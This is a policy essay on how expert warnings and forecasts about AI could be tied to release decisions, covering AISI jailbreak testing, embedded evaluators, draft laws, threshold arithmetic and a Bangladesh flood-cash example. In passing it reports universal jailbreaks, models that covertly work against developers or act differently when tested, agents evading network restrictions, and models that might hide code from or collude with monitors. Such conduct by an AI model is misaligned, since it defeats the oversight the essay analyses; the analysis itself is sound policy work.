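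The institute's advice has probably had most effect on safeguards. Its staff look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The government reports that the time staff needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). A minister added that the institute works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before many people use the models. Companies have good reason to take this kind of advice, since a fix may cost little and a public jailbreak is embarrassing.

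But the department was praising its own institute, and companies also improve their safeguards for other reasons. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that the wide differences between systems usually depend on how much effort and money the company has put into its defences. Companies decide how much to spend on fixing the weaknesses the institute finds.

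The institute also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested over those two years. Companies sold advanced models throughout that period, so a known way around the safeguards evidently did not prevent release. This may have been reasonable, because if every system fails a test, a rule against releasing those that fail would block every release. A flaw that takes experts several hours to find is also less dangerous than one that takes minutes.

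Voluntary access may also discourage a government from making access compulsory. In September 2026 more than 20 countries supported a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing before release, but Britain did not sign it. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* quotes Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, who thought Britain wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because of its special access to American models through the institute. Jones had left the government and was trying to change its position, but his explanation is plausible because a country that relies on American companies for voluntary access could risk losing it by regulating them.

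### A warning to the prime minister

The institute's most visible influence in 2026 was on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it. He was relying on a letter from the institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter is foresight from a body that mainly tests existing models. According to Inc. Russia, the institute drew on three years of research and on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. It warned that using AI to build AI could speed up progress considerably in 2027, but acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress down.

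Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. No rule obliged him to respond to the letter. However, he may have been using it to support a course he had already chosen, because he had planned to devote his first speech to the United Nations, in September, to AI, and he had himself asked the institute to publish the letter. He left the institute's powers unchanged. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation. The institute was preparing draft standards, which would also be voluntary.

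On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. Burnham had phoned him two days earlier and pressed him on the risks, and outside evaluators were already working inside Anthropic. The company's own staff had probably been discussing a delay for longer than two days. Any of them might have prompted the decision, and the dates alone don't show whether the prime minister or the institute did.

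### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators need to start work before a model is finished, according to Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives other reasons to start sooner. A model can do damage while only the company's employees are using it. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs, which a test of the model doesn't cover. And a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from usual.

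In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun doing so by December, on different terms.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six researchers from METR received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't block them. Anthropic may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR can disclose the removal and say whether it thought the request was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

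OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its six-person team will stay for four months, with access limited to what the agreement covers. Apollo may publicly explain those limits.

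In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He hopes OpenAI will use the pilot to move toward the fuller version.

Even with employee-level access, the METR team may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some problems unexamined. He is probably right that the team can't vouch for the whole company, but it could still change a decision by finding one serious fault, if decision-makers pay attention.

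Neither company has promised that much. METR's agreement gives it access and the right to publish, but by the test used earlier, it has a formal link to a release only if a written rule requires Anthropic to wait for METR's view or respond to it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

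The right to publish could still partly substitute for a duty to respond. If METR finds that Anthropic's staff raised a danger and managers dismissed it, METR can say so publicly, which makes it riskier for managers to dismiss such warnings. This works best before a release, because a critical report published two months afterwards may embarrass the company but can only change its later decisions.

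### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their most advanced models during training and use, and commission independent assessments. Each company is also supposed to have an independent board committee that receives the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

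That committee would come close to creating a duty to respond if the accord were binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company could ignore an audit without breaking the law. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, but this is weak evidence that the accord caused the agreements, because Altman had made a stronger promise more than two weeks before anyone signed it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement leaves out Altman's promise. The accord may have given the company an easier public standard to meet.

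Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, including how companies report breaches. Even if the 120 days had started on the day of the accord, the deadline would fall in late January 2027.

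States have gone further than the federal government. California has passed laws to create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, brought forward their start in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Registration helps to establish who is competent to audit a company, but a further rule is needed to make the company act on the result. Illinois and New York also have laws on the safety of the most advanced models. Several of the bills in Congress discussed below would override some or all of the three states' laws.

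### Powers already in force

The European Union has the most complete chain from an expert warning to a release decision. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

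The Commission may use these powers when the scientific panel described earlier sends it a qualified alert, but it doesn't have to, so the link is weakest between the alert and any action. An alert also has to concern a concrete and identifiable risk, which makes the panel's formal link better suited to evaluators than to forecasters. If the experts expect that models built in 2028 will be able to run cyberattacks without human help, they can tell the Commission, but that prediction is a poor basis for an alert about a model on sale today.

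The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can act quickly without any such chain. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models with strong cyber abilities. Anthropic said access stopped on 12 June because of the export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. For 18 days, the government restricted a commercial AI model that its developer had been willing to offer.

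UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models* gives national security as the reason for the order. It was formally a security decision, made under laws meant for sensitive exports and not under any rule about AI safety advice. It is unclear whose judgement persuaded the officials. The Commerce Department houses both the government's AI testing centre and its export controls, so testers could have supplied the evidence, or security officials could have acted on their own view of what foreign users might do. If testers prompted the order, it gives foresight bodies an example of influence without a veto; otherwise, it shows only that governments can restrict models when they want to.

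The order also raised doubts abroad. In July, British MPs cited the restrictions as a reason to question whether the UK could rely on its allies for important technology. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* warns of losing access "at the whim" of partners. Other governments may accept a restriction more readily if experts have published the reasons for it, but export controls don't require this.

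### Who would advise and who would decide

In the autumn of 2026, politicians, companies and experts made several proposals to give governments clearer power over releases. Under all of them, someone outside an AI company would check its models, but the proposals differ on who would make the final decision.

| Proposal | Who gives the advice | Who could stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
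|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee, *Guardrails for growth* | AI Security Institute and independent verifiers | A new regulator, within limits set by ministers | Recommendation to the British government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators on a federal register | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | With lawmakers |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Licensed verification organisations | The federal government | Under revision by one of its sponsors |
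| Senate draft | In dispute | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Stalled |
| California's expert panel | Licensed auditors | State officials | Recommendation; legislators could propose bills from 7 December |

The Commons committee's proposal separates the roles most clearly. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. Keeping the institute out of enforcement might help it stay on good terms with companies, although they would know that its findings could now be used against them.

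The committee published its report on 18 November and wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. In a statement twelve days later, Burnham promised a law on cyber security but no power to stop a release. Any British law would have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights for anyone to download.

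Anthropic's draft bill puts more steps between the expert and the decision. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that an evaluator who finds an imminent threat has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which may ask a judge in Washington to suspend the model. The threat must involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and it must either put more than 50 people at risk of death or severe injury or threaten over $1 billion in damage. Much like the EU's scientific panel, the evaluator has a guaranteed route to an official, but the department or the judge can still decline to act.

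The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with others in July, would make large developers publish plans for managing severe risks and submit to outside review. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that under the June draft that preceded the bill, licensed auditors would check every six months whether a company was following its own safety plan, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A company with an undemanding plan might pass such an audit easily. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, says the bill goes further by holding companies and verifiers to a common standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk.

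The June draft would also have established the American testing centre in law and given it $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget. The centre could have planned its work without depending on each administration's goodwill, though Congress would have had to renew the arrangement after three years.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing whether to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and to let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts. The choice of tester would determine who advises on a release, because whoever designs the tests also decides which dangers to look for.

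### The main objections

Sponsors of these plans all face the objection that a power to block models would hold back useful technology. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and treats the race with China as a priority. A mistaken block can do real harm, because customers lose a tool and a rival gains time. The Commons committee replies that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Using OECD estimates of AI's effect on productivity, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure doesn't measure how much of the gain depends on safety law, so it isn't evidence that the law's economic benefits would exceed its costs.

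Others think the American bills would let the government act too late. Fathom wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Anthropic's draft also requires the threat to be imminent. If evaluators thought a model had a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would kill 2,000 people within two years, the expected number of deaths would be 100, twice the figure in the draft, but a judge might well decide that the threat wasn't imminent. Forecasts would therefore have little effect on releases even if evaluators and judges believed them.

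One argument for a demanding threshold is that a government should have to prove something definite before it stops a company from selling its main product, and a forecast is hard to prove. This argument is stronger against long bans than against milder measures. An official who can't justify withdrawing a model over a 5 per cent risk might still be justified in requiring tighter limits on who can use it.

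Anthropic wrote the bill itself, which invites suspicion. The draft would stop every other federal department from suspending a model and would override some state laws. It might also prevent a repeat of the June order against Anthropic's models, if a court treated a ban on foreign customers as a suspension. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* says of OpenAI's call for regulation that a company with billions of dollars can afford expensive compulsory testing more easily than a small rival can. Self-interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and Anthropic's draft would give the government a power over releases within the United States that it does not clearly have now. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes the company as calling its policies "sensible", but lawmakers would do better to ask who else had reviewed the thresholds.

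The sharpest disagreement is over whether officials should need a court's approval before they act. California's four experts recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Anthropic had written to Newsom on 15 October proposing that officials go to court instead. It also opposed building a complete off switch into models, preferring to shut down the faulty AI agent or cut off the customer misusing it.

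Court review protects a company from officials who are mistaken or want to punish it, and protects customers who may depend on the model. But it takes time, and a system attacking computer networks could do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare their case. Anthropic's narrower measures would often be enough if the company can find the faulty agent and is willing to act. The California power is meant for cases where the company isn't willing. A shutdown that lapses after a few days unless a judge confirms it would address much of each side's objection.

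None of these powers would help much after a company had published a model's weights, so the Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

### After the American elections

The FRONTIER Act's prospects changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. In September, Obernolte had told an audience that he hoped for a committee hearing that month and perhaps a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement.

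That last provision addresses a danger that forecasters have described for years and that the British institute raised in its letter. If it became law, outsiders would have to examine a company's research process long before there was a finished model to test. But a bill must pass before the present Congress ends in early January or start again in the next one, and Trump could veto it. Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if everyone votes. California may therefore act first. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to write "real shutdown authority" into state law.

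## Rules under which a forecast triggers action

Under all of those proposals, someone would still have to decide whether a particular warning justified stopping a model. An automatic trigger removes that decision by releasing money or halting an activity once a forecast reaches a probability agreed in advance. This is the strongest link a forecast can have to action, because the forecasters don't have to persuade anyone at the time. However, a badly chosen threshold could do a lot of damage.

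### Setting the threshold

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might cause a disaster. Let *C* be the cost of delaying the release, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, and *p* the chance that it happens without a delay. Let *e* be the share of the expected loss that a delay would avert, perhaps because the company would use the time to improve its safeguards. The expected costs are:

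- release now: pL
- delay: C + (1 − e)pL

Delaying is cheaper if C + (1 − e)pL < pL, which simplifies to:

p > C/(eL)

If a delay costs $200 million and would halve the expected loss from a $10 billion disaster, the threshold probability for delaying is 200 million ÷ (0.5 × 10 billion), or 4 per cent. A forecast of 5 per cent would therefore justify the delay, even though the disaster probably won't happen.

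The threshold depends heavily on *e*. If the delay would avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, so pausing has little point unless somebody uses the time to fix something. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company that expected to bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss would set its threshold at 40 per cent, so it could fully believe the forecast and still release a model that the public would want it to hold back.

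The formula is hard to use for human extinction because a very large *L* pushes the threshold close to zero, and forecasters can't reliably tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000.

### False alarms

Suppose that 5 of every 100 releases are dangerous, meaning that each would cause the $10 billion loss if nobody delayed it. Forecasters flag 80 per cent of the dangerous releases and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. On average, this gives:

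- correct alerts: 0.8 × 5 = 4
- false alarms: 0.1 × 95 = 9.5
- total: 13.5 alerts, of which about 30 per cent are correct

Most alerts are false because there are 19 safe releases for every dangerous one. Acting on an alert is still worthwhile, since its 30 per cent chance of being correct is far above the 4 per cent threshold. The table compares three policies, again assuming that a delay averts half the loss.

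| Policy | Average number of delays | Cost of delays | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Delay flagged releases | 13.5 | $2.7 billion | $20 billion | $17.3 billion |
| Delay everything | 100 | $20 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |

The forecasts are valuable mainly because they let most safe releases go ahead. Only about 1 per cent of unflagged releases are dangerous, which is below the threshold.

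But the rule may not last long enough to produce these gains. There is roughly a one in three chance that the first three alerts will all be false, in which case companies will have spent $600 million on delays that prevented nothing. A correct alert may not help the rule's reputation either, because when a delay prevents a disaster, the alert looks like a false alarm to outsiders. Legislators might then repeal the rule, or raise the threshold so high that no forecast reaches it. It would help to announce at the start that about 70 per cent of alerts will probably be false, so that nobody treats the first few as proof that the rule has failed.

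### Cash before a flood

Some aid agencies already follow such rules in disaster relief. Under forecast-based financing, also called anticipatory action, they agree on a trigger, a plan and a source of money before a disaster, then pay out when the forecast meets the trigger. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a United Nations pilot that used this approach in Bangladesh before the severe floods of July 2020.

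The trigger had two stages, both based on forecasts for one measuring station on the Jamuna River. The first required a forecast chance of more than 50 per cent that, ten days later, the river would pass a level it reaches about once in five years. The forecast met this condition on 4 July, and the World Food Programme began phoning households to check their details. The second stage followed on 11 July, when the five-day forecast put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The programme then had to pay, using money from a UN emergency fund.

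Pople and colleagues don't describe anyone who could override the second trigger, though the World Food Programme still decided details such as which areas to help and how to send the money. A permanent scheme would probably need someone with the power to override the trigger in case the measuring equipment broke. But if that person could cancel payments for any reason, the trigger would be only advisory.

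It sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food, to 23,434 households. More than half of the payments went out on 14 July, three days after the second trigger. Some went out as late as 30 July, but on average households received the money a week before the flood peaked in their area. Anticipation Hub, a network for agencies that do this kind of work, puts the payment at $53 and says it reached people 100 days earlier than aid did after the 2019 floods.

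To save time, the programme had paid people through only one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile payment companies, bKash, and excluded households on the same lists that had no working bKash account. The evaluation used these excluded households as its comparison group, so it was not a randomised trial. Ten to twelve weeks later, researchers phoned and interviewed 6,803 households from the group chosen for payment and 2,235 from the excluded group. The right-hand column below adds the estimated effect of the transfer to the comparison group's average.

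| Outcome | Comparison group | Group chosen for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Did something to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The households chosen for payment also lost somewhat less property. The last row shows the largest effect but is less reliable, because it comes from a smaller survey that asked 1,441 households to recall the flood five months later. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, though adults in the paid group were eating better.

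Households with working accounts had slightly more schooling, and they may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure. The study also compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show that paying before a flood is better than paying the same amount soon afterwards. The money itself may not have caused the extra preparations, because the payment could have served as a warning. Only 60 per cent of the comparison group said they had received any early warning.

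The Bangladesh case shows that a trigger can turn a forecast into payments within days, but the conditions were favorable. The country's river forecasts are very accurate after decades of investment, and a false alarm would have wasted little money because the payments would still have gone to very poor families.

### Why AI is harder

A false alarm about an AI model would be more wasteful than one about a flood, because a needless delay benefits few people. AI disasters are also much rarer than floods. If only 1 release in 1,000 were dangerous, the forecasters in the earlier example would flag about 101 of every 1,000 releases. Each flagged release would have only about a 0.8 per cent chance of being dangerous, so acting on an alert would no longer be worthwhile.

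There is also too little past data to show whether the forecasts are accurate. A river forecaster can compare predictions with the water level every day. Suppose an AI forecaster gave each of 50 releases a 4 per cent chance of disaster. If those forecasts were exactly right, there would still be a 13 per cent chance of no disasters (0.96 multiplied by itself 50 times). If the true risk were only 1 per cent, the chance would be about 60 per cent. Fifty releases without a disaster would therefore suggest that the forecaster had exaggerated the risk, but would fall far short of proving it.

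Unlike a river, a company can also react to a forecast. It might make its model safer, which is the purpose of the rule, or it might hide worrying results or rush out a release before the forecast reaches the threshold. Even if the company makes its model safer, its reaction makes the forecaster's record harder to judge.

### Automated forecasters inside companies

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes a trigger for regulating AI that tries to address some of these problems. He thinks capability thresholds may trigger action too late, because a model could become dangerous in a way nobody has measured. He wants regulators to act instead on forecasts that AI models make from inside information.

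The scheme would work as follows:

1. A government agency, or an outside body under contract to it, builds several forecasting systems from different advanced AI models.
2. These systems get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company.
3. Each system independently estimates the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carries on as planned.
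4. A rule fixed in advance combines the estimates for different dangers into one headline figure, perhaps by taking the highest.
5. If that figure passes a threshold, the company pauses development of its most advanced models and people carry out a detailed audit.
6. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

The questions would have to be as exact as a betting contract. In one of Abaluck's hypothetical examples, OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available to developers before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Forecasters would estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

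He accepts that AI models may not yet be good enough for this. His analysis uses ForecastBench, which scores forecasts by people and AI models. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so he had to link them to newer models through older models that made forecasts in both periods. He finds the best models have improved and now appear roughly level with the typical member of the public, but are still worse than superforecasters. He would therefore add less frequent forecasts by superforecasters until the automated systems were shown to be as good.

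To test the systems, regulators would first have them predict things that happen more often, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of a disaster. They could check whether inside information helped the systems beat superforecasters and prediction markets. This is a sensible test that would expose a system that was bad at everything, but a system could be excellent at predicting release dates and still be unable to estimate the likelihood of a pandemic.

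The proposal also has trouble keeping companies' research confidential. To stop one company's model from leaking another's research, Abaluck would run the forecasting systems in secure environments with no outgoing network connection. The systems would output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. A month after he published the idea, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during the Hugging Face incident, so regulators couldn't assume the isolation would hold.

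Companies might hide information, and he proposes penalties for this up to criminal prosecution. The AI models a company is developing might also hide code from the forecasting systems or make a deal with them. Using several forecasting systems and concealing their identity from the companies should make this harder, but he doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code. Forecasting systems trained on similar data could also make the same mistake without colluding.

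He does not set a threshold. He says a risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a year would require immediate action, but only as an example of an obviously unacceptable risk. Taking the highest estimate as the headline figure could also understate the total risk. With a threshold of 4 per cent, two independent disasters with a 3 per cent chance each would not trigger a pause, although the chance of at least one would be 5.9 per cent.

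Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give only *p*, the risk if the company continues. The threshold formula also needs *e*, the share of that risk a pause would remove. Abaluck acknowledges that his forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which. The human audit would have to find out whether anything useful could be done during the pause.

### Forecasts in the EU's code of practice

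European rules already give AI companies' forecasts a formal role, though a much weaker one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance in other ways.

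A company that signs must divide the main dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, into risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. For each danger, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and how uncertain it is.

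The estimates go into the company's safety framework, which it must send unredacted to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. After putting a model on the market, the company must reassess the framework at least once a year, considering how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never see the estimated dates.

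No particular date or probability in these estimates triggers action. A company that put the chance of reaching the next cyber tier within six months at 60 per cent would have to tell the AI Office, but the estimate alone wouldn't oblige it to pause or spend money. Under a separate rule, a company that finds a model's risks are unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, must take steps to keep them acceptable before it proceeds, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model.

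That second rule lets foresight affect a release before a test confirms the danger. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could decide that its planned safeguards will be enough at the next tier. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must at least choose their tiers in advance, which leaves them less discretion when a release is due. This helps most if the AI Office objects to tiers that are too lenient.

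A company also has a reason to predict that dangerous abilities are far away, because an early date invites questions about its safeguards. Comparing companies' forecasts might expose this bias. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies that had signed the code discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. A company that expected to reach a tier three years later than the others would then need to explain why, although a combined estimate wouldn't help if every company's date were too late.

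The AI Office would need staff to make such comparisons. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the latest AI developments and work out what they meant for the Office. They asked for a foresight unit with strong technical skills.

With such a unit, the AI Office could try a two-stage trigger like the one in Bangladesh. For example, a company might have to start building the next tier's safeguards once the forecast chance of reaching that tier within a year passed 20 per cent. It would have to stop a release only if tests then showed that the model had reached the tier and the safeguards weren't ready. A false alarm at the first stage would mean paying for some safeguards too early, which is much cheaper than delaying a release.

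## Keeping linked advice independent and usable

A company that must start building safeguards once its own forecast passes 20 per cent has an incentive to keep the forecast below that level. Formal links can damage advice in this and other ways, and the fourth premise of the argument for links is that this damage is smaller than the benefit of the advice being used more. As a rough guide, the earlier calculation implies that a link that triples the chance that advice changes a decision is worth having as long as the advice keeps more than a third of its value.

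### How links damage advice

Officials who must act on a study, or explain why they won't, have more reason to want convenient results. Havas and colleagues warn that close attention from policymakers can lead to "re-interpretation" of foresight to suit political purposes. For example, if a panel concluded that people could plausibly lose control of AI by 2030, a ministry might summarise this as a finding of no immediate danger.

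Decision-makers can also choose agreeable advisers, which becomes more tempting when they can't ignore advice they dislike. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group. Finance ministries often strongly influence who leads the independent bodies that check their budgets, according to the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025).

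Advisers may soften a warning to keep their access. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. This is one person's testimony, and it doesn't show that any auditor gave in to the pressure. But METR has more freedom to publish than some other evaluators, and those that need a company's permission to do so probably feel the pressure more.

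Advisers without a formal link also soften their findings, as the British flood study reportedly did for the Treasury, so the fourth premise concerns only the extra damage a link does. Some links may make advice franker. The pressure Saurous described arises because companies can stop cooperating, but an adviser with a legal right to be heard, such as the Climate Change Committee, has less to lose by being blunt.

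### Support that is strong and distant

Havas and colleagues think political support for foresight should be both "strong" and "distant". Ministries are more likely to take up the results if a senior politician cares about them, but if that politician is too closely involved, people may dismiss the work as party politics, as readers did in Sweden. They admit that this balance is difficult and depends on the context.

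A written rule can help because it can require decision-makers to wait for advice and answer it in public while giving them no say over the method or findings. European law on national budgets has moved in this direction. A directive adopted in 2024 applies the comply-or-explain principle to the assessments of fiscal councils, the independent bodies that check budget forecasts and compliance with borrowing limits. It also requires national law to forbid the councils from taking instructions from anyone. Governments still influence appointments to the councils and set most councils' budgets, so the councils remain fairly close to government.

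Advisers most need distance from the decision-maker while they are working. Before that, the decision-maker should help choose the question, since otherwise the answer may be of no use. Afterwards, officials need time among themselves to turn the findings into a plan. Havas and colleagues note that the Dutch and Austrian exercises, which fed directly into policy, needed to balance closed phases of this kind with open phases involving many participants.

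They also see a trade-off in how far ahead a programme looks. Participants think more freely about a period slightly beyond current plans, but their work is then less likely to have an immediate effect. An AI foresight body could, for example, give a company a forecast about its next model, which the company would have to answer, and separately publish scenarios for the 2030s that require no reply.

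### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

California's expert panel proposed that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. Auditors could also be paid a fixed fee regardless of their findings.

To compare these remedies, suppose a company pays an evaluator $1 million per review and plans four more releases. The evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of being hired for each of them after a mild report, but only a 50 per cent chance after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected $1.6 million in lost work (0.4 × 4 × $1 million), more than the fee for writing it.

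- **Fixed fee:** The expected loss is still $1.6 million, because the problem is the next contract and not the size of this payment.
- **Licence:** Suppose a softened report carries a 5 per cent risk of losing a licence worth $10 million in future work. Softening then has an expected cost of $0.5 million, so it still pays. The risk would have to exceed 16 per cent to change that.
- **Assignment by lot:** The expected loss falls to zero, because the report doesn't affect who gets the next job.

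A fixed fee would do even less to reduce the pressure Saurous described, which is about continued access, not money. Assignment addresses that pressure directly, as long as the company must admit whoever the state sends.

Assignment could also go wrong. Officials might pick evaluators who share their views, although a lottery or rota would prevent that. If few organisations can test the most advanced models, evaluators will soon return to the same companies and rely on the same staff to explain the systems. The panel apparently expects companies to keep paying evaluators, since it proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Payment by the company matters less if the company can't choose its evaluator. Assignment looks like the most promising remedy, but that judgement comes from reasoning about incentives, and California's version is only a recommendation.

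### Fiscal councils

Governments forecast their budgets every year and soon learn how accurate the forecasts were, so fiscal councils offer the kind of statistical evidence that AI safety lacks. The councils' powers also vary. According to the European Commission, 5 of the 31 councils in the EU produce the economic forecasts that underlie the budget and another 14 endorse them. The councils in Finland and France only assess them.

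Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, compared forecasts in 27 EU countries in years with and without a council, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit every country in the same year. Their main measure was the primary balance (government revenue minus spending, excluding interest on debt). Having a council was associated with a forecast error about one percentage point of GDP smaller, a reduction of roughly two-thirds of the average error. The estimate is imprecise, since a result this strong would occur by chance slightly less than one time in ten if councils made no difference.

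Governments with councils also complied more closely with their limits on deficits and spending. This effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for errors in budget forecasts, which suggests that councils improve compliance partly by making forecasts more accurate.

Tougher fiscal rules, on the other hand, were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that governments may have used optimistic numbers to look as though they would comply. This supports the worry that forecasters bias a forecast once it has consequences, but the optimistic forecasts came from the governments bound by the rules, not from the councils. An AI regulator should therefore be reluctant to let a company make the forecast that triggers the company's own obligations.

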